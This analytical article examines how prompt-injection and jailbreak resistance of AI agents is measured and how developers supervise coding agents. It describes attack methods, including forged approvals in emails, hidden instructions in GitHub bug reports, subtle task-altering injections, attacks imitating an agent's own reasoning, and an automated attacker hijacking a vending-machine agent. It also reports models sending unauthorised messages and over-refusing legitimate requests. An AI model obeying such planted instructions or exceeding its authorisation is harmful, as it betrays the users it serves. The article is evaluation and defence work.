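INFUSE did not find newer models consistently harder to attack. The attack success rate halved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 but more than doubled between two generations of Gemini Flash-Lite. These rates rely on an AI judge, but a separate automatic check for traces such as stolen files showed changes in the same directions. A spending cap cut short Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, so its 3.2% rate, the lowest in the study, is not evidence of resistance. Attack success also depends on the setup. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replayed 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding tools, only 22.4% succeeded again.

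Comparing figures from different system cards is even riskier. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. For its successor, Opus 4.8, it reported an attack success rate of 7.03% in coding. Resistance may have fallen, but Gray Swan designed its Shade attacker to keep improving, so the newer model may have faced a stronger attacker.

### Age, capability and training

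Newer models are often more capable, which makes the effects of age and capability easy to confuse. INFUSE includes two models that differ in capability but not in age, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano, which OpenAI released together in August 2025. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on GPT-5-Nano. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for genuine steps in its task and carried them out alongside the user's work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

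Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates of the 13 models in the Arena with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack (r = −0.31). The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

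Capability may still make a difference. With so few models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with either a strong protective effect or a mild harmful one. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 using another knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, in a comparison that left out GPT-5.

The developer seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. On the IPI benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe influence its resistance more than its capability does. Capability may help within a family, since the larger Claude models resisted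 attacks better than the smaller ones in the Arena, but Anthropic may also have trained them differently.

Training a model against some attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared injections with fixed goals, chosen without regard to the user's task, with injections that slightly alter a legitimate answer. Suppose a user asks for a workshop announcement. An attacker could tell the model to print "HACKED" instead, or to change the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. and leave everything else correct. A model that has learned to reject obvious departures from the task may still change the time.

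The tests covered seven models, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, the version of Llama with extra training against injection that sent many unauthorised replies in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test. With three attempts per task, fixed-goal attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks, attacks that introduced an error on 36.7%, and attacks that added something harmful, such as a private phone number, on 18.4%. All seven models were more vulnerable to the subtler attacks. When a lab says it "trains against prompt injection", developers should therefore ask which injections it used.

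### Jailbreaks

Progress against jailbreaks is weak evidence of progress against prompt injection. A chatbot should never give a member of the public instructions for a biological weapon, so a lab can train the model and its filters to recognise that material wherever it appears. But the harmful action in an injection may be one that the agent routinely performs for legitimate reasons, such as sending an email.

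The UK AI Security Institute has measured models' resistance to jailbreaks by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

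Measuring how long experts take to jailbreak a model has an advantage over scoring it on a fixed list of prompts, because experts adapt to each model. But a determined attacker can spend seven hours on a jailbreak, and once someone has found one, others can copy it. Labs also put special effort into blocking biological misuse, so the gain may not extend to milder prohibited requests.

OpenAI also reports better results for its newer model. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models were expected to score lower.

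To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. Multi-turn results are especially useful because single prompts can make a model look far safer than it is. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming tools, raised its jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using multi-turn scenarios.

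### Why scores can improve faster than models

As a fixed test ages, it increasingly favours newer models. People or programs developed its attacks to break the models of the time, so the attacks suit the weaknesses of those models rather than those of newer ones. Labs can also train later models on the same or similar attacks.

Tests with adaptive attackers can have the same problem. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade learned from attacking an earlier set of models, then applied what it had learned to the latest ones. Previous system cards included results from a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the coding and IPI scores do not measure what attackers could do after studying Opus 5.

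*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows that injection detectors, small filters that screen the material an agent reads, can score misleadingly well on a benchmark if they were trained on inputs from it. PIGuard's developers had trained it on more than a thousand inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. It caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, with false alarms on 1% of harmless material. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, it caught 2.1% at the same false-alarm rate.

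Liu's results are for filters, so they don't show how much this effect inflates language models' scores. In one encouraging case, a detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections. It shared no training data with any of the benchmarks, but it had learned from material resembling an agent's inputs.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the test set from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, whose attacks once succeeded against nearly every model, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for similar reasons. A near-perfect score on such a test shows that a model resists those attacks, but it cannot show further progress or a decline.

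New contests with human attackers avoid stale attacks, but their results depend on who takes part. Four of the five reusable attack templates in the Arena data each came from a single participant. Dziemian and colleagues link sudden jumps in the number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates like these. Skilled attackers of agents are already scarce, so if a few of them miss the next contest, attack success rates could fall even if the models are no better.

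### The case against "nothing has improved"

These biases are too small to explain all the progress. Labs may have trained their models on the 2025 attacks, but a model that resists those attacks is still safer against anyone who copies them. Opus 5 also improved on tests with different attackers and in different settings, which would be unlikely if Anthropic had only trained it to pass one benchmark.

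Some of the best evidence comes from a test without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an assistant emails in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of cases, while GPT-5.4 sent none. Training on old injection attacks probably doesn't explain the difference, because the emails contained no injection.

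GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-5.2 against the emails refined on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 89.3% on GPT-5.2. But an assistant that accepts most forged approvals is still unsafe to use on a company's email without supervision.

A team that believes all models are equally weak has no security reason to upgrade, and may keep using a model that attackers can hijack several times as often as a newer one. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the success rate per attempt was more than eight times as high against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Lower rates help even when attackers can retry, because every extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

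### Whether agents will always be open to injection

Attack success rates can fall even if nobody ever eliminates prompt injection. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking is getting much better in specific cases. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

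Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a proof of a narrower claim. Their emailed refund request might carry a genuine approval in one situation and a forged one in another, with the assistant unable to check which it has received.

Because the assistant has the same information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability, q. If the approval is genuine, the assistant wrongly refuses with probability 1 − q. If the approval is forged, it wrongly pays with probability q. The two error rates always add up to

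(1 − q) + q = 1.

An assistant that pays 10% of the time stops 90% of these forgeries but also refuses 90% of the genuine requests that look the same. More training can change how often it pays, but it cannot reduce both errors at once.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof does not depend on how a model reads its input, because a forged approval is a claim rather than a command. A reader of Schneier's post objected that other architectures seem possible, and that the paper on which Schneier based his claim of impossibility was about jailbreaks, but neither objection affects the proof.

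The proof assumes that a pair of indistinguishable situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that whether one does depends on the application and on what the agent can verify. They predict, but do not prove, that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy. The proof also does not show how often real attackers will find such a situation. A model could still reject every crude injection it meets, so a low measured rate of successful attacks does not contradict the proof, which does not imply that all models are equally vulnerable.

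A perfect test score does not refute the proof either. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios are independent, the rule of three shows that this result is compatible with attackers breaking about 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts.

An agent can expose some, but not all, of an attacker's false stories by checking company records, verifying the sender's identity cryptographically or asking the user. When these checks can't settle whether a story is true, an agent acting alone must sometimes refuse a genuine request or obey a false one.

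## What surveys and usage data show about developers' beliefs

No researchers appear to have asked developers how resistant they think a named model is to attack and where that belief came from. The closest studies cover how much developers worry about AI agents, how much they trust them and how closely they check them. The answers are indirect evidence of what developers believe about a model's resistance, and they cannot show whether those beliefs are too optimistic or pessimistic.

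Most of the studies are about coding agents, which read a project's files, edit code and run commands on a developer's computer. Use of agents is growing quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller. Coding agents often ask for permission before they act, and researchers can count these requests.

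### What developers say about trust and risk

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited respondents mostly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%), holding excessive permissions (64%) and running unsafe commands (62%). However, someone with all of these worries about agents in general could still think their own model would resist an attacker.

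Developers' understanding of their agents comes largely from what they can see. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who could answer at length, described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

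About 74% of survey respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning, though 42% said they sometimes skipped the reasoning or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. These habits are suited to finding ordinary mistakes, but they are less reliable against the kind of attack that won in Gray Swan's Arena, where the agent's reply to the user had to look normal.

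Trust in a product affects what developers allow. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 57.0% were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation. This is probably the closest the data comes to measuring beliefs about resistance to attack, but it doesn't separate trust in the tool from trust in the vendor, or experience from reputation. It also doesn't show what respondents trusted the tool to do. A developer may trust an agent to write good code without having any view on whether a stranger could hijack it.

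The agent's surroundings mattered to more people than trust did. About 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81% when the access had clear limits. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only access. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, because an agent that can only read cannot delete anything, but it gives less protection against indirect prompt injection. The content an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions, which the agent may carry out if it also has permission to send messages or run commands.

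Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, asked 15 professional software engineers about the security of code that AI tools write. Most rated their trust in the tools' output between 4 and 7 out of 10. They applied similar trust to routine and security-critical code, so a developer's overall score is a poor guide to how they will treat a risky task. The study did not cover prompt injection, and a developer's trust score for AI-written code does not show what they think about it.

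Teams that build agents have seldom put their security assumptions on record. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial agent products that IBM researchers attacked in 2025. After the attacks, the researchers asked the development teams how they had been protecting the products. One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes whenever a user tagged a report. Its developers said that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent."

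The researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report that the agent could read but that were invisible on the web page, so the user was consenting to something they could not see. The team had also relied on a list of permitted commands and on cloud servers that had previously hosted ordinary applications safely. The attackers got round the list and ran their own commands on the servers.

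The second product let customers design their own agents, and its makers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using the agents for real work. The builders of both products relied on users to provide security, though two products cannot represent the industry. Studies of what users do suggest that relying on them in this way is unwise.

### The gap between concern and behaviour

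Developers who know about the risks do not seem to be more careful about approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of those who answered the question knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these 147 developers, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incident or concern. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and where they had been recruited, the odds of doing this were still about 2.8 times as high in the first group, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.8.

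The survey cannot establish whether hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at a single point in time. The careless approvals may have come first and caused some of the incidents that people knew about. Some of what they knew about may also have had little to do with approvals, such as an agent writing passwords or keys directly into a program, which a developer would look for in the code rather than in a permission request.

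Other signs of caution were no better at predicting how closely developers reviewed their agents' actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Chance could easily explain that gap. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

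An earlier survey found a similar pattern among people who let agents act without asking for approval. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, surveyed 112 programmers, researchers and students (124 according to another passage of the paper). Of the 64 who used an auto-approve feature, 49 understood its risks, and 44 of these said they would or might keep using it. The published figure combines those two answers. Many cited efficiency and convenience, which suggests that they accepted the risk rather than denied it.

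Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and then watched 14 of them write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they could compare what the engineers said with what they did. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instructions to the model, including those who had just discussed the relevant weaknesses. (In one passage, the paper gives the number who left it out as 12.) Only two noticed security problems that the task description had not pointed out. One of them, who had about a year and a half of experience, saw that the new code would let any user edit anyone else's profile.

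The artificial setting may account for part of this. One engineer was satisfied with the result for the study but said it would not have satisfied him at work. The same doubt applies to a much larger experiment by Anthropic.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study that an outside research company ran with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

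The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers probably did not become that much more confident in the model's security during one session, so habit and fatigue are better explanations. People who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share of developers who would protect their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. It is also unclear how many were developers by profession. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text, but the label in the chart that the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog is "paid developers". Without a refusal rate for harmless commands, it is hard to know how many of the 143 recognised the danger and how many just refused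 requests more often than other people.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", an automated check that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Willison accepted that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is better than manual approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

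Other experiments make the low refusal rate more believable. Salerno and colleagues cite one by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

People may also overrate their ability to notice trouble. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied users of AI agents in general. About 75% felt sure they could notice problems with AI, but only 8.6% noticed the risk in a basic test. Participants who had bad experiences with AI in the past were just as overconfident. Those who noticed attacks had started out with less trust in agents. This is some evidence that trust affects vigilance, though a third factor, such as technical knowledge, could explain both.

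### Why an approval does not reveal a belief

A developer who approves a command without reading it may believe that the model is safe from hijacking. But the developer may also have decided, perhaps without thinking about it much, that reading the request is not worth the time. Let p be the chance that the command is harmful, L the time needed to repair the damage and c the time needed to read the request. If reading would always reveal a harmful command, it saves time on average only when

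p × L > c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 20 seconds. In a disposable test environment that takes ten minutes to rebuild after a bad command, a developer saves time by skipping the check if p is below about 3%. On a computer with access to a company's live database, where repairs might take 100 hours, skipping the check saves time only if p is below one in 18,000. Two developers who both skip the check may therefore have estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of 600. If people miss most dangerous commands even when they look, checking prevents less damage and both thresholds rise.

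Three of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the damage it can do. Another had three hours left before a deadline, so they let the agent generate the code, tested that it worked and shipped it without reading it. One said that approving requests by hand "really is exhausting." A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time.

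Some developers may have shifted their attention from approval requests to the agent's output. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary, so developers who approve requests quickly may still be supervising the agent. Watching and intervening works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but less well when it takes an action that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

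Usage data are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code and regards this as a sign that many click without thinking. That may well be true, but most requests are for routine, safe commands. If only one request in 100 deserved refusal, an attentive user would still approve 99% of them, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether users are paying attention.

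The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a piece of work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. A plan can be wrong in ways that matter to the developer immediately, for instance by solving the wrong problem. Respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues likewise intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Much of developers' supervision seems to be aimed at catching incompetence, so neither a high rejection rate for plans nor a low one for commands is much evidence of how they view attackers.

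Settings are slightly better evidence of developers' beliefs than single clicks because someone has to choose them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and most of those rules allowed almost any command. But Anthropic does not say how many of these sessions ran in sandboxes or on projects with nothing valuable in them. A developer who thinks the model is easy to hijack could reasonably choose the same settings in those cases.

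For similar reasons, Salerno and colleagues warn designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Repeated approval is even weaker evidence of a belief about security, and only a direct question could establish such a belief.

### Where developers get security advice

The engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed remembered getting advice from Stack Overflow, official documentation, YouTube tutorials and blogs before language models. They have since replaced much of this with conversations with an AI tool.

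Bappy and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Acar and colleagues, which found that the sources developers consulted significantly affected the security of their code. Copying answers from Stack Overflow helped to spread vulnerabilities. An answer could solve the programmer's immediate problem and still be insecure, and the programmer would see only that the code worked.

Johnson and colleagues found in 2013 that developers neglected tools that scan code for faults, partly because the tools' warnings did not give enough context to judge how serious a fault was. A developer who reads that a model has a 2% attack success rate, without being told the number of attempts or the attacker's skill, similarly lacks the context to judge how serious the risk is.

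Neither study was about beliefs in a model's resistance to attack, and there is still no research on where those beliefs come from. The interviews by Salerno and colleagues offer a few clues. One practitioner gave the vendor's reputation and its safeguards against dangerous operations as reasons to grant permission. Two had become more willing to grant it after gaining experience with particular agents or models, and another had grown more trusting as the tools matured, but someone who had read "horror stories" about agents had become more cautious. These individual accounts are too few to show which influence is strongest or whether developers usually respond to stories and experience in these ways.

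Developers can misjudge even things they experience every day. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, when they had taken 19% longer. A model's resistance to attack is harder to observe than the time a task takes, because most developers rarely see anyone try to attack one.

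## What system cards measure and what readers take from them

A developer who rarely sees an attack can still look up an attack success rate in the vendor's system card. Labs often give these rates to a tenth of a percent, but the rate for the same model can be under 1% or over 60% depending on who wrote the attacks, whether the attacker could revise them, how many attempts were counted and which protections were running.

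### The Claude Opus 4.5 curve

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Gray Swan chose a fixed set of attacks from its Agent Red Teaming contest, all of which had worked on several models. It ran them against Opus 4.5 and some rivals, and measured how often at least one attack succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

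These attacks were much stronger than a typical first attempt, because each had already worked against other models. But they stayed the same however Opus 4.5 responded. Anthropic warns in the card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses "will likely achieve higher success rates".

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would succeed in 38% of scenarios within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate was close to this at ten attempts (33.6%) but far lower at 100 (63%).

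Differences between scenarios can explain almost all of the shortfall. Suppose that attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The three rates would then be

- one attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 = 4.7%
- ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34%
- 100 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) = 63%

The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and attempts drawn from a fixed set of attacks aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again. Still, the example shows that a curve can climb steeply, then level off well short of 100%. More attempts with the same attacks would add little, although a new kind of attack might succeed in the remaining scenarios.

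### Three headlines from one test

Each figure on the curve supports a different headline. The 4.7% suggests that Opus 4.5 stops 95% of strong attacks, the 33.6% that ten tries are enough to break a third of applications, and the 63% that the model usually fails. The Decoder's full headline said that Opus 4.5 resists injections better than its rivals "but still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". That is a fair summary, because the comparison with rivals and the curve measure different things.

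The most relevant figure depends on how many times an attacker can try. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may get only one attempt at the recruiter's software. Someone attacking an email assistant can send 100 messages, although the later ones may attract attention.

Even researchers can attribute a system card's figures to the wrong test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, in coding environments. The card's results for that test are much lower. With extended thinking, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

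Narisetty and colleagues then describe Opus 4.5 as a defence whose chance of failure "climbs toward certainty under repetition", but neither set of figures shows this. Their broader point, that a model's trained resistance isn't guaranteed to hold, doesn't depend on this error.

### Thinking, safeguards and small tests

Extended thinking made an even bigger difference when Shade attacked Opus 4.5 through a computer's graphical interface. None of the attacks worked when extended thinking was on. When it was off, Shade succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, or 14.3% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

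These percentages fit a test with only 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives in later cards, so each scenario moves the score by about seven percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, turning the safeguards on raised the share of broken scenarios from 85.7% to 92.9%, but this is a difference of only one scenario. The perfect score is just as imprecise, because zero broken scenarios out of 14 is compatible with attackers breaking as many as 19% of similar scenarios.

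Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In a separate test of its browser extension, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards had a rate of 1.9%, much lower than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. A developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 4.5 without Anthropic's safeguards should expect a rate closer to 8.0%, and only if the attacks are similar to those in the test.

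### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6

OpenAI reports the percentage of all the attacker's queries that its model resists. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% against direct injection and 99.79% against indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.23% against indirect injection. Astra's failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 0.21%, a 21-fold difference that is hard to see in the scores. At a 0.21% failure rate, an attacker with 330 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI does not report the chance of success over repeated attempts in its own injection test.

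*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. But the main text of OpenAI's card attributes the 99.99% to Astra. The card shows GPT-6 Sol's indirect results only in a plot, and Cross took the 97.13% from a blog's analysis of the card.

The blog's figures may be wrong. It reports that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, resisted 95.80% of attacks, so 4.20% succeeded. TechRepublic reported a 2.94% success rate for attacks on that model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures imply that Luna got worse, but OpenAI describes "substantial improvements" for both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Either the blog misread the plot or OpenAI changed the test between the two reports. Until we know which, 97.13% is at best an estimate.

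### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI's injection scores come from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training procedure, self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it train together. OpenAI's post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

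Each round starts with an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal. For example, the defender might be searching the web while GPT-Red controls one search result and has to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red tries an attack, reads the defender's response and revises the attack until it is ready to submit a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works, unless automatic checks find that it broke the rules, for instance by editing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so each side has to learn something new as the other improves.

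GPT-Red has more information than most real attackers. This usually includes the user's latest message, and sometimes the defender's entire run and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. But GPT-Red can alter only one tool response or a limited set of files, while a real attacker might plant text in several places.

One attack it discovered imitates the defender's private reasoning. The planted text cites an invented policy and argues from it that the agent should run a command, and the defender treats this argument as its own earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

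GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and sell that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that attacks from automated testing can work on a live product, though GPT-Red had a description of the system and had practised on an accurate simulation of it.

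OpenAI's comparison with human attackers is harder to interpret. In a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 roughly matched humans when it wrote a single attack, so the human figure may represent single attacks. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks. It is clearly a strong attacker, but the comparison doesn't show that it would succeed six times as often as a person given the same number of tries.

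### When the examiner is also the teacher

OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, so the models may have learned GPT-Red's patterns of attack, even though OpenAI keeps the test environments out of training. A Gray Swan test in the Astra card gives some idea of how much this matters. Using 1,810 attacks from human contests, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, a 3.5-fold improvement. Against GPT-Red, the improvement was 18-fold. Astra also had safeguards on in Gray Swan's test, which may account for some of the 3.5-fold improvement.

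Astra became harder to attack, but probably by less than GPT-Red's scores indicate. Training against an automated attacker still seems worthwhile, because some of the resistance carried over to attacks that people wrote.

The card's section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, also shows the limits of automated tests. GPT-Red wrote 16,600 malicious emails, which OpenAI mixed with harmless ones and delivered in 100 simulated runs. None succeeded, nor did another 2,638 attempts in which GPT-Red refined its emails after each failure. Human testers, however, found weaknesses. OpenAI changed the agents' rules for asking permission and retested some of the scenarios, but it launched dots while still addressing known vulnerabilities. It judged the risk acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several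 applications.

### What "saturated" means

Labs call a test saturated when recent models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test gives little information about how hard the models are to attack. OpenAI applied the word to benchmarks on which its latest models scored above 97%. A model that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts.

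OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions it released in ChatGPT in August, reports results from a test of known injection attacks through connected apps. GPT-5.3 Instant resisted 99.8% of the attacks, while GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that Gray Swan tested failed in at least a fifth of cases within 15 attempts, so someone who saw only the card's scores might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved injection before GPT-5.6 came out.

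Jailbreak tests can mislead in the opposite direction. In the GPT-6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of prompts in one category of biological risk, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI's attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran the test without its products' filters. The 5.8% therefore mainly shows that the attackers' prompts were effective, not that GPT-5.6 Sol helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests.

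A model can also score well on jailbreak tests by refusing too much. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's good jailbreak results may reflect a tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Developers comparing jailbreak scores also need to know how often each model refuses harmless requests.

### Comparing two labs

Scores from two labs' own tests are not comparable. GPT-Red's average over all queries and Anthropic's results from 129 browser environments come from different attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts.

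Gray Swan's IPI benchmark comes closer, since both labs report results from it, but the same model's score can vary considerably between cards. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The later ones come from its card for Claude Fable 5.1 or, for GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's Astra card.

| Model | Test | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
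| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Shade, coding, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.3% |

The IPI benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks in the earlier card to about 1,800 in the later ones. Anthropic's version went from 28 scenarios to 37.

The most likely cause of the change in the coding test is a filter. In the later card, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 ran with classifiers that send an older model any requests that may pose cyber or biological risks. Opus 4.8, one of these fallback models, had done much worse than Opus 5 in this test. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic doesn't list among the models with fallbacks, scored the same as before. A score reported for Opus 5 may therefore partly measure another model.

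Despite these problems, a large enough gap between two models' scores can still indicate a real difference. Fable 5.1 failed 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts on 1,804 attacks, and Astra failed 8.5% of the time on 1,810 attacks from the same two rounds of contests. That gap is much wider than the shifts that followed the benchmark's expansion, so Fable 5.1 probably resists this kind of attack better. The same reasoning wouldn't justify choosing a model that fails 4% of the time over one that fails 5% of the time.

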